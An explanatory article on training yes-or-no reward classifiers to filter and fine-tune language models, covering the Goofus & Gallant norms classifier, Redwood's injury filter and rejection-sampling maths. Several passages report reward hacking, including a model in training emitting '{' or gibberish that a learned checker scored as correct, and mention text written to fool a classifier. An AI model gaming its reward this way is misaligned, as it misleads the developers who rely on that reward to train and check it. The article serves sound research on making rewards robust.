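# Using a yes-or-no reward classifier to filter a language model's text and to fine-tune the model

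## Language models, human labels and rewards

A reward classifier is a model that gives a piece of text a yes-or-no label. People read examples and label each one acceptable or unacceptable, and developers train the classifier to predict those labels. The classifier can then label far more text than people could read. Developers can use it to filter out unacceptable sentences after a language model writes them, or they can use its labels as rewards in further training so that the language model produces fewer such sentences. What counts as acceptable depends on the project. In one project it meant behaviour that conforms to social norms, and in another it meant a story in which nobody gets hurt.

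### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind much of the early work on this subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them.) The model computes a number for each candidate word, its logit. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

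P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "She opened the", and the model gives "door" a probability of 0.5, then "and" 0.1, then "left" 0.2. The continuation "door and left" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01.

To generate text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless continuation on one run and a nasty one on the next. Developers often divide the logits by a number below one, called the temperature, to favor the more likely words even more. At a temperature of one half, a word that was four times as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

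Log-loss measures how poorly the model predicted a word that occurred. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. In the example, the three losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 1.61, which add up to a sentence log-loss of 4.61, or 1.54 per word. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here about 4.6, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely words. Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, reported perplexities of about 24, 34 and 81 for three versions of GPT-2 that they had adapted to science-fiction summaries, plot outlines and everyday stories. Perplexity does not measure whether a text is decent or true, and a stock murder scene can have low perplexity because it is very predictable.

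Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to lower the log-loss on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller body of text that the developers have chosen, and the model's output becomes more like that text. Developers can therefore fine-tune a model on acceptable sentences to make it produce more of them. This works up to a point, but it requires enough acceptable sentences, and Peng and colleagues turned to a classifier partly because no very large collection of normative text existed.

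Learning from examples has a deeper problem. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that log-loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate the bad examples as well as the good ones. When they trained a model on human judgements of quality instead, people preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples, the figure was 43%.

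### A verdict on a whole sentence

A judgement of quality usually applies to a complete sentence. "He pushed the old man out of the path of the bus" and "He pushed the old man into the path of the bus" differ only slightly, and no word in the second is objectionable on its own. Peng and colleagues give the example of a passage that quotes toxic speech to criticize it. A filter that judges each word separately will misclassify such a passage.

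This makes the label awkward to train on. In ordinary training, the text already contains the right next word, and the log-loss changes smoothly with the weights. If one weight rises slightly, the probability of "door" rises or falls slightly. The gradient lists these small effects, one for each weight, and the training program uses it to determine which way to move them all. A label on a generated sentence has no such link to the weights, because the random draw has already fixed the words by the time the label arrives. Changing a weight by a millionth leaves the sentence and its label the same, so the gradient of the label is zero. A larger change may produce a different word and make the label jump from 0 to 1, but there is no gradual change in between to indicate which direction would have helped. A "no" also doesn't supply the sentence that the model should have produced.

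The probability of producing a given sentence changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Let C(s) = 1 if the classifier accepts sentence s and C(s) = 0 if it rejects it. The model's pass rate, the share of its output that the classifier accepts, is the sum of P(s) × C(s) over all possible sentences, and this sum has a gradient. There are too many possible sentences to add up, but a policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE can estimate the gradient from a sample of the model's output.

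Developers can use the classifier's verdicts to filter the model's text or to fine-tune the model. Filtering discards each rejected sentence and samples another until one passes. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires extra computation for every request. Fine-tuning does the extra computation once, during training, so that the model rarely produces rejected sentences, but it risks changing the model in other ways too.

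### Measuring how far the model has moved

The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text from the new model, we divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the old one and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to texts that were unlikely under the old one.

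A case with two outcomes shows the arithmetic. Suppose the base model, meaning the model before any work with the classifier, produces acceptable text 80% of the time, and fine-tuning raises this to 95%. The divergence of the new model from the base model is

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.80) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.20) ≈ 0.094

The divergence is about 0.140 when the two models are swapped, so their order matters, most of all when the filter is perfect. All of the filtered text is then acceptable, and the divergence of the filtered process from the base model is ln(1 / 0.80), or about 0.223. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because the base model sometimes produces text that has zero probability under the filtered process. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) relies heavily on this asymmetry. An ordinary language model gives every text at least a tiny probability,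 so its divergence from the filtered process is always infinite and cannot serve as a training target.

The example treats all acceptable texts as one outcome, which hides how the model distributes probability among them. A model that produced the same acceptable sentence 95% of the time would also score 0.094 on the two-outcome calculation, but its divergence over individual texts would be far larger.

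Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model. They subtracted β × log(π / ρ) from each reward, where π is the probability of the text under the model in training, ρ is its probability under the base model, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the strength of the penalty. They wanted the penalty to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the text close to the kind on which the reward is reliable. They also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only style. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty as needlessly conservative.

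### From comparisons to yes-or-no labels

Researchers had tried for years to learn rewards from people when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work at scale. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward and adjusts itself to receive more. Such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to score. So people compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and a second network learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, with labellers who picked the best of four continuations. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the fine-tuned model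 to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. The method worked less well for summaries, where after 60,000 choices the model learned mostly to copy sentences from the source. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes much of this to labellers, who could work quickly by selecting whichever summary copied. It also reports that a coding error once flipped the sign of the reward overnight. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the error rewarded the model for such text, and by morning it produced only that, in fluent English.

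Work on yes-or-no classifiers of this kind started with a comic strip. In *Goofus & Gallant*, which has run in an American children's magazine since the 1940s, Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character in each sentence provides its label. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from the strip, trained classifiers on half of them, and found that the best one labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly. They hoped that such a classifier could steer the behaviour of other systems, but did not test this. Peng and colleagues, a team that included two of the same researchers, later used the classifier in place of the reward model that Ziegler's group had learned from comparisons, and reported 27–61% less non-normative text. In August 2021, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took up a similar design to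 practise preventing a failure that must never happen even once. Its test case was a story generator that must never describe a character being injured. Redwood planned to filter the text with a classifier first, and then to train a single generator against that classifier. The resulting paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), is about the filter.

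### Yes-or-no rewards in 2026

Yes-or-no rewards are now a standard part of training language models, but most of them no longer come from human labels. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program that checks the answer replaces the learned reward model. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or runs tests on code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach famous. The paper's first model received rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Most open reasoning models now rely on the method, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

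Many things people want from a language model can't be checked against a known answer. DeepSeek's first model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how training on checkable rewards was followed by later stages of training on examples and preferences to address this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many such rounds are now normal for leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model scores one at a time. A rubric can also give partial credit where a yes or no would be too coarse.

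Safety training still uses human-style yes-or-no labels. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" and trained a reward model on single responses to tell the two apart. This is essentially the *Goofus & Gallant* design with far more data. They did not use learned reward models for mathematics or code, because they had seen such models exploited during large-scale training. They used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

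Their caution points to the main difference between a learned classifier and a checking program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make a task checkable whenever they can, because a program takes little compute, returns the same score every time and cannot be swayed by flattery, whereas a learned reward is an approximation that is wrong in places. Checkers are less dependable than *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) suggests when it describes checkable rewards as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) lists realistic faults in checkers, such as accepting the first number that appears in a response, which give high rewards to wrong answers. More often, a mathematics checker rejects correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that when three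 popular rule-based checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but that on a hard set of problems recall fell to 0.78, so they rejected about a fifth of the correct answers, often over notation.

So both kinds of reward make mistakes, but it matters more whether the model in training can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Some other models do much worse under such errors, but random errors have no pattern for a model to exploit. In a different experiment, on arithmetic, the reward wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound reward.

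A learned classifier can develop false accepts of this second sort without anyone planting them. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to catch correct answers that the rules had missed. On a fixed test, it had higher precision and recall than the model they had started from. When they used it as part of the reward, the reward rose sharply after about 450 rounds of training, while a separate check by GPT-4o, a stronger model, showed that real accuracy was falling. The model in training had started giving answers that consisted of a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the classifier accepted as correct.

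Their checker wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They also tried one that gives its verdict directly, as a reward classifier does, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This is encouraging, but that checker could compare each response with a correct answer, whereas a classifier of social norms or injuries has only the text and what it learned from the labels.

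## Training the classifier on human judgements

What a reward classifier learns depends on the question its labellers answer. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research chose to have their classifier detect injury in generated stories because people without special training could recognise it and a fairly small model could learn it. They told labellers to count a sentence as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. The injury had to begin before the sentence ended and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries.

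Frazier and colleagues used a looser criterion. They had workers label each story sentence normative or non-normative, and told them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. But surprising behaviour, such as giving away a fortune, isn't always wrong, so a classifier trained on these labels will sometimes confuse the two.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLBFF* that every label should state its criterion. The most upvoted comment is the funniest on some Reddit forums but usually the most correct on a mathematics forum, so a label that just says "good" mixes several standards in unknown proportions. They also prefer a yes or no to a five-point scale, because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. When they used a language model to turn written feedback into verdicts on specific criteria, only 13.8% of the verdicts were "partially", and they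 discarded those.

Developers also have to decide what to do when labellers disagree. Frazier and colleagues collected five answers per sentence and dropped the contested sentences, which left 555 of 900 in one collection and 445 of 800 in another. Dropping them gives clean labels but makes the test easier than real use, where the classifier must also label contested sentences. Peng and colleagues kept such sentences and used the majority verdict of at least three workers.

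### From labels to a score

Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text, and add a small final layer that outputs a single number z. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the text is acceptable. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss over N labelled texts:

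L = −(1/N) × Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is 1 if people accepted text i and 0 if they rejected it. This is the same log-loss used to train a language model, but with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary. For an accepted text, the loss is 0.11 if the score is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.61 if it is 0.01, so the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

The Redwood team worried that cross-entropy loss rewards the wrong improvements. Their classifier estimated the probability that a text was injurious. For an injurious text, the loss falls by the same amount when that estimate rises from 50% to 100% as when it rises from 1% to 2%, since both changes double the probability. If the classifier rejects everything above 2%, only the second change matters. The team tried mean squared error and several loss functions of their own, but the resulting classifiers behaved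 much like their existing ones.

If 80% of people would accept a text and 20% would reject it, a score of 0.8 gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss. Training with this loss therefore encourages calibration, which means that people accept about 80% of the texts that score 0.8, about 30% of those that score 0.3, and so on. Training doesn't guarantee calibration on new text. To check it, developers set aside some labelled texts, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with the share that people accepted. If the two differ, developers can fit a correction that scales and shifts z.

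The mix of labels in the training set also affects calibration. Suppose developers include every rejected text five times. This multiplies the classifier's odds of rejection by about five, so a text with a 2% chance of being unacceptable looks as though it had a 9% chance. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give a formula for the distortion in a closely related model. With two labels, the log-odds of acceptance shift by

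ln(H₁ / Q₁) − ln(H₀ / Q₀)

where Q₁ and Q₀ are the true shares of acceptable and unacceptable texts, and H₁ and H₀ are their shares in the training set. Rho and Lee advise against resampling for this reason. However, the shift is the same for every text, so in principle it leaves their ranking alone, and developers can undo it by moving the threshold.

The last step is to test the classifier on text from the generator, since that is what it will have to judge. A classifier that does well on human-written sentences can do worse on generated ones. Redwood addressed this from the start by replacing the next sentence of each story with one from its own generator before labelling. Peng and colleagues trained on human-written sentences, then tested on generated ones.

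### Yes-or-no labels and comparisons

Most reward models for chatbots have learned from comparisons instead. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each response a score r. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function again. The training loss for one comparison is −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser).

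The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give A an 88% chance of winning, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Suppose both responses describe a murder and the labeller picks the less gory one. Training raises that response's score relative to the other's, but the data doesn't record that both were unacceptable. Yes-or-no labels do record this, and they also give the score a natural cut-off at 0.5, where people are as likely to accept a text as to reject it. Developers who want a stricter filter can move the threshold.

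The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on comparisons does not measure quality on an absolute scale. Wang and colleagues give the example of a score of −14.5, which is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) nevertheless recommends Bradley–Terry models for thresholding and filtering because they score each item separately. Even so, someone has to label some items acceptable or unacceptable to find out where the threshold should go.

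Rho and Lee avoid the problem by letting labellers reject every response. Their model scores each response relative to this "reject all" option, so a score above zero means the response is acceptable and a score below zero means it is unacceptable. The standard can vary with the prompt, since people may forgive a small error in a poem but not in a factual answer. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had already included a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but those pairs were left out of training.

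Comparisons have advantages, though. A yes-or-no label can't show that one acceptable text is much better than another, and people often find comparing easier than scoring. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both compare and rate the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement between experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. The ratings were still needed to set the scale. Without them, the average gap between two methods of turning comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 grew from 0.157 to 0.282. The ratings used a five-point scale, so some of the disagreement in them may reflect the scale problem that Wang and colleagues hoped to avoid with yes-or-no labels.

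Comparisons are not especially stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and made the same choice 68% of the time. This fell to 58.6% when they had originally found one answer only slightly better. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studied language models as judges, reports that comparisons can also amplify unimportant differences in tone or style.

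*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model on numerical rewards for individual responses with training it on the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt. Taking differences cancels anything that raises or lowers all the rewards for a prompt together. This helps when the model can't represent such shifts, but it can make the estimates noisier. In a simulation without such shifts, training on the rewards themselves did better. In a test with real language-model responses, training on differences did better once there were at least 64 labelled responses per prompt, and with 512 it reduced the loss from choosing a worse response by 10–24%.

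Their test was to pick the best response to a given prompt, so a shift that affects every response equally is irrelevant to it. Such a shift matters a great deal for a filter, though. If a prompt sets up a sword fight and nearly every continuation injures someone, the classifier should reject nearly all of them, but training on differences would remove the information required to do so.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that models trained on yes-or-no labels can also compete at ranking responses. They trained reward models to judge whether a response met a stated criterion, such as clarity or accuracy, and found that these could outperform Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data. Their benchmarks measure whether a model picks the better of two responses, so the result gives little evidence about whether the cut-off is in the right place.

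### The Goofus and Gallant classifier

The labels for the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier took almost no work to obtain because they came with the comic strip. Frazier and colleagues used strips from 1995 to 2017, to avoid outdated norms, and replaced the two names with pronouns so that a classifier couldn't score perfectly by looking for the word "Goofus". Their best classifier used BERT, a Google language model designed more for reading text than for writing it. Training on the strip raised its accuracy from 61.4% to 90.8%.

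Twenty people who tried the same task matched the strip's labels only 81.8% of the time. The classifier had seen hundreds of examples of what the strip's creators considered proper, while the people presumably relied on their own sense of it, so the comparison hardly shows that the classifier is a better judge of conduct.

The classifier transferred less well to other stories. Frazier and colleagues tried it on *Plotto*, a 1920s catalogue of plot ideas, and on plot summaries of science-fiction shows and films. Without further training, it scored 74.1% on *Plotto*, but the published precision and recall imply that about 74% of those sentences had the same label, so always giving that label would have worked just as well. The classifier's verdicts had a correlation of 0.34 with people's, so it had learned something, but not enough to use without further training. After some training on labelled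 *Plotto* sentences, it reached 83.8%. The same procedure raised its accuracy on science fiction from 65.0% to 87.4%.

Peng and colleagues then tested classifiers of this kind on sentences GPT-2 generated, treating the majority verdict of crowd workers as the correct answer. They also tested classifiers for toxic comments and for sentiment in reviews.

| Type of text | Accuracy on corpus text | Accuracy on generated text | Sentences in the crowd test |
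|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 89.67% | 81.25% | 100 |
| Science fiction | 87.51% | 82.11% | 300 |
| ROCstories | 94.56% | 90.57% | 100 |
| Toxic comments | 94.27% | 86.84% | 400 |
| Review sentiment | 93.90% | 88.14% | 200 |

They concluded that any difference between generated and human-written text was probably inconsequential. That seems too generous, because accuracy fell in all five cases, which is unlikely to be chance. On *Plotto*, the error rate rose from about 10% to about 19%, but the size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. With only 100 sentences, the margin of error on the second figure is roughly eight percentage points either way. Some of the fall may be due to a difference in difficulty between the tests. If the corpus tests still left out the sentences on which Frazier's workers had disagreed, they were easier than the crowd tests.

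Overall accuracy also doesn't show how much the classifier adds. In a separate test, people judged about 73% of the *Plotto* model's sentences non-normative and about 73% of the science-fiction model's sentences normative. A program that always gave the more common label would be about 73% accurate on either model's sentences, compared with 81% and 82% for the classifiers. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false accepts from false rejects, although a developer may care far more about one than the other.

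ROCstories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life, has the best figures of the three story collections. These figures aren't evidence of transfer, because the comic-strip classifier did poorly on these stories and Peng and colleagues collected new labels to train a new classifier. The poor result is a little surprising, since going for a jog or taking a test is much closer to the world of the comic strip than a space battle is. One possible reason is that most such everyday events are neither good nor bad, and the classifier had never seen a neutral sentence because every panel of *Goofus & Gallant* is a lesson.

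*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025), by the team that built the original classifier, describes the same sentences along with 819 of the images, and reports that BERT now labels 94.05% of the test sentences correctly. On the smaller set of sentences that have images, a text-only BERT classifier reached 72.90%, and adding the images raised the best result to 76.77%. The size of the training set can't explain much of this gap, because the smaller set had 655 training examples and Frazier and colleagues had done far better with about 690. The classifier's accuracy clearly depends a lot on which sentences are in the test.

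Al Nahian and colleagues also asked crowd workers which of 27 social principles each panel upheld or violated. The workers agreed only moderately (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because one action can involve several principles. They give an example that even the simple good-or-bad label handles badly, in which a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke the camera and apologises. Breaking the camera was bad and owning up was good, but workers can choose only one label.

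### Redwood's injury labels

Redwood collected far more labels. Its initial training set contained 166,210 snippets, each with three sentences from a fan-fiction story and one from the generator. More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. New labellers had to match Redwood's own answers on ten test snippets, and staff audited a sample of the work. Most training snippets (89%) got a single label.

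Injuries are rare in ordinary stories. In a later test set that Redwood did not select for violence, people found them in 2.4% of snippets. A classifier trained on such a sample would have few injuries to learn from, so the researchers searched for violent passages with hand-written rules. One rule looked for "sliced" near a word for a weapon, with no mention of food such as bread. These searches raised the share of injurious snippets in the training set to about 10%. The higher share also made the classifier more cautious, because training on more injuries raises the injury score a model gives to doubtful text.

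Labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and Redwood treated "Unsure" as injurious. If labellers can't decide whether a fall down the stairs would leave a bruise, for example, the classifier learns to give similar falls high scores, which moves the boundary towards harmless text. Redwood also settled tied votes in favour of the more injurious label.

Finally, Redwood repeated injurious snippets up to five times in training. A missed injury then adds up to five times as much to the loss as a false alarm of the same size. At a factor of five, injurious snippets would make up about 36% of the training examples. Rho and Lee warn against this resampling, and it does make the raw scores too high to read as probabilities. That did little harm here, because Redwood set its threshold by testing the quality of the filtered stories. A preliminary experiment suggested that repeating the injurious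 snippets improved performance, but the effect was not statistically significant.

All of these choices reduce false accepts but increase false rejects. That is sensible for a filter, because the generator can produce another sentence when one is rejected. At the thresholds Redwood eventually used, its classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless completions.

Two labellers disagreed on only 0.39% of the unselected test snippets, but 97.6% of those snippets contain no injury, and most are easy to label. The 391 disagreements are numerous compared with the 2,447 injuries. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the snippets that people had deliberately written to fool the classifier, so the definition of injury was least clear on the texts where clear labels mattered most for the classifier.

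The number of labels needed varies. Several hundred were enough for the comic-strip classifier. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* used about 7,400 ratings of generated music and poetry, but its reward model still performed poorly and was easy to fool. The experimenter suspected that he had too few ratings.

### Whose judgement the classifier learns

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, points out that people's preferences, unlike answers to mathematics problems, are not ground truth. They depend on instructions, culture and time pressure, and reasonable people may disagree. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier learned the manners taught by one American children's magazine around the turn of the century. Frazier and colleagues had workers in the United States label the other stories, after removing the openly racist or misogynistic plot ideas from *Plotto*.

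Peng and colleagues address the question of whose values the classifier reflects. They say the method isn't tied to the norms in *Goofus & Gallant*, and that anyone with labelled examples from another culture could retrain the classifier. They add that even American culture is not uniform, and concede that their results might not hold for classifiers trained on other sources. As evidence that the technique is general, they offer their experiments with toxicity and sentiment. Those experiments show that it works with other classifiers, but they don't show that it would work with another society's norms, which may be harder to learn from a small set of examples. Retraining also requires someone to find or write a foreign equivalent of *Goofus & Gallant*, and Peng and colleagues say such sources are hard to find.

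Sentiment appears to be a poor substitute for normativity, even though labelled reviews are plentiful and bad behaviour tends to come with negative words. A character can rob a bank cheerfully, for example, or weep at a funeral. Peng and colleagues compared their normativity classifier with SentiWordNet, a resource that rates words as positive or negative, on 600 sentences, half from the science-fiction summaries and half from GPT-2. The two gave conflicting labels to 46.92% of the sentences. Some of these conflicts must be errors, because software produced both sets of labels. The 2025 corpus paper also found a mismatch when it compared a stronger sentiment model with the comic strip's own labels. The model matched 62.46% of those labels, compared with 94.05% for a classifier trained on the strip.

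The other large limitation is that both the comic-strip classifier and its successors judged one sentence at a time, without context. Peng and colleagues list as non-normative a generated sentence in which a character slaps a door and locks it behind some other people. The sentence doesn't show whether he is imprisoning them or protecting them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may miss behaviour that is wrong only in context, and that GPT-2 could then keep producing it.

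Redwood also showed its labellers and its classifier the three sentences before the one being judged. This context makes it possible to label the sentence correctly, though the classifier can still get it wrong. In one snippet, a character insists that he is fine, and someone tells him to look at his hand. "What about it?" he asks. Redwood's first classifier accepted the next sentence, "It's your only one!", as harmless.

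## Rejecting generated text with the classifier

Someone wrote the snippet about the missing hand on purpose, to fool the classifier. Ordinary generated text is easier to judge, and developers can use even an imperfect classifier to filter it. For each prompt, the program does the following:

1. Sample a continuation from the base model.
2. Run the classifier on it to get a score.
3. If the score is on the acceptable side of the threshold, output the continuation and stop.
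4. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1, unless the program has reached its limit on draws. In that case, use a fallback.

This procedure is called rejection sampling. It needs a limit on the number of draws because the base model may almost never write an acceptable continuation of some prompts. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood allowed 100 draws and output nothing if the classifier rejected them all. The chance of 100 rejections in a row is negligible if the classifier accepts half of the continuations of a prompt, but 37% if it accepts one in a hundred. Other fallbacks are a stock refusal or a switch to a different model. A program that output its last draw instead would output rejected text on the prompts that most need a filter.

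### What the filter does to the model's output

Let a(y) be the probability that the base model gives to text y, and let A be its pass rate. The program outputs an accepted text y on the first draw with probability a(y). To output it on the second draw, the program must first draw something that the classifier rejects, which has probability 1 − A, and then draw y. Adding up all the possible draws gives the filtered distribution:

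p*(y) = a(y) × [1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …] = a(y) / A

For a rejected text, p*(y) is zero. Limiting the number of draws removes terms from the sum, which reduces the probability of every accepted text by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same.

Suppose the base model continues a prompt in only three ways: "He waved" with probability 0.4, "He left" with 0.2, and "He stabbed the guard" with 0.4. The classifier rejects only the stabbing, so A, the probability that a continuation is accepted, is 0.6. After filtering, the probabilities are 0.67 for waving and 0.33 for leaving, so waving is still twice as likely as leaving.

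If a sample passes with probability A, the program makes 1/A draws per output on average. It always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − A it has to start again, so the average number of draws, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − A)E, which gives E = 1/A. A pass rate of 60% means an average of 1.67 draws per output, and a pass rate of 1% means 100.

The KL divergence from the base model is −ln A. It is the average, over accepted texts, of the logarithm of the ratio between a text's new and old probabilities, and that ratio is 1/A for every accepted text. The divergence is 0.51 in the example, 0.69 when the classifier accepts half of the texts, and 4.6 when it accepts one in a hundred.

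Dymetman proves that this is the smallest change that can remove all of the rejected text. Let q be any other distribution that produces only accepted texts. Since a(y) = A × p*(y) for all of these texts, its divergence from the base model is

KL(q ‖ a) = KL(q ‖ p*) − ln A

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the filtered distribution. A model that always wrote "He waved" would also have a perfect pass rate, but its divergence would be 0.92 instead of 0.51.

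The factor 1/A also limits the harm from the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly accepts a nasty sentence, filtering makes that sentence 1/A times as common as before. The procedure doesn't search for sentences that the classifier gets wrong.

### How much bad text survives

All of the filtered text is acceptable to the classifier, but people may disagree. Let B be the share of the base model's output that people would reject, m the share of this bad text that the classifier accepts, and f the share of good text that it refuses. By Bayes' rule, the share of bad text in the filtered output is

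B × m / [B × m + (1 − B) × (1 − f)]

The denominator is the pass rate A. Odds may be easier to work with, since filtering multiplies the odds that a text is bad by m / (1 − f). Each good text that the classifier rejects therefore slightly raises the share of bad texts in the output, besides requiring extra draws.

Peng and colleagues didn't use their classifier as a filter, but their science-fiction results are enough to estimate how well it would have worked. People rejected 26.58% of the sentences from the GPT-2 model adapted to science-fiction summaries, and the classifier rejected 35.11%. In a separate test, the classifier's labels matched people's on 82.11% of generated sentences.

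Suppose that all three figures describe the same population of sentences. The classifier and the people then disagree on 17.89% of sentences, each of which is either a false accept or a false reject. The classifier rejects 8.53% more of the sentences than people do, so false rejects must outnumber false accepts by that much. This makes false rejects 13.21% of all sentences and false accepts 4.68%. Out of 10,000 sentences:

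| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 6,021 | 1,321 | 7,342 |
| People reject | 468 | 2,190 | 2,658 |
| Total | 6,489 | 3,511 | 10,000 |

The classifier rejects about 82% of the bad sentences and about 18% of the good ones. After filtering, 468 of the 6,489 remaining sentences are bad, or about 7%. The model generates about 1.5 sentences for each one accepted.

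The assumption of a single population is plausible, since both tests used 300 sentences from GPT-2 models adapted to the same summaries, but the result is sensitive to it. With 300 sentences, the agreement figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Varying it within that margin, with the other two figures fixed, gives a surviving share of about 4% to about 11%. The calculation also treats all prompts alike, although differences between them affect the result.

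For many purposes, reducing bad text from 27% to 7% is well worth an average of half an extra draw. The filter would be far from adequate for a system that must never fail, because about one sentence in 14 would still be bad.

### Redwood's threshold

Redwood's classifier estimated the probability that a sentence contained an injury, so lower scores were better. Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold for the baseline classifier at 0.174%, far below the obvious choice of 50%. The baseline was the version from before Redwood trained on examples written to fool the classifier. The program discarded any sentence for which the classifier's estimate was above this threshold, which is about a 1-in-575 chance of containing an injury.

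A threshold this strict makes sense only if discarding good sentences does little harm to the quality of the text, so the team measured that effect. Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered continuations of the same prompt and chose the better one or called a tie, which counted as half a win for each. The researchers could then simulate a filter by applying a classifier and a threshold to these continuations and checking how often the ones that passed beat ordinary continuations. This let them try many thresholds without collecting new comparisons. They chose the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the filtered text's win rate stayed above 48%, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

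To check the simulation, the researchers filtered continuations for 5,000 prompts and had people compare each with an unfiltered one. If none of 100 draws passed the filter, they counted the comparison as a loss for the filtered text. The filtered text won 49.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. With three later versions of the classifier, it won between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time. All four results are below 50%, so filtering probably does reduce quality, but only very slightly.

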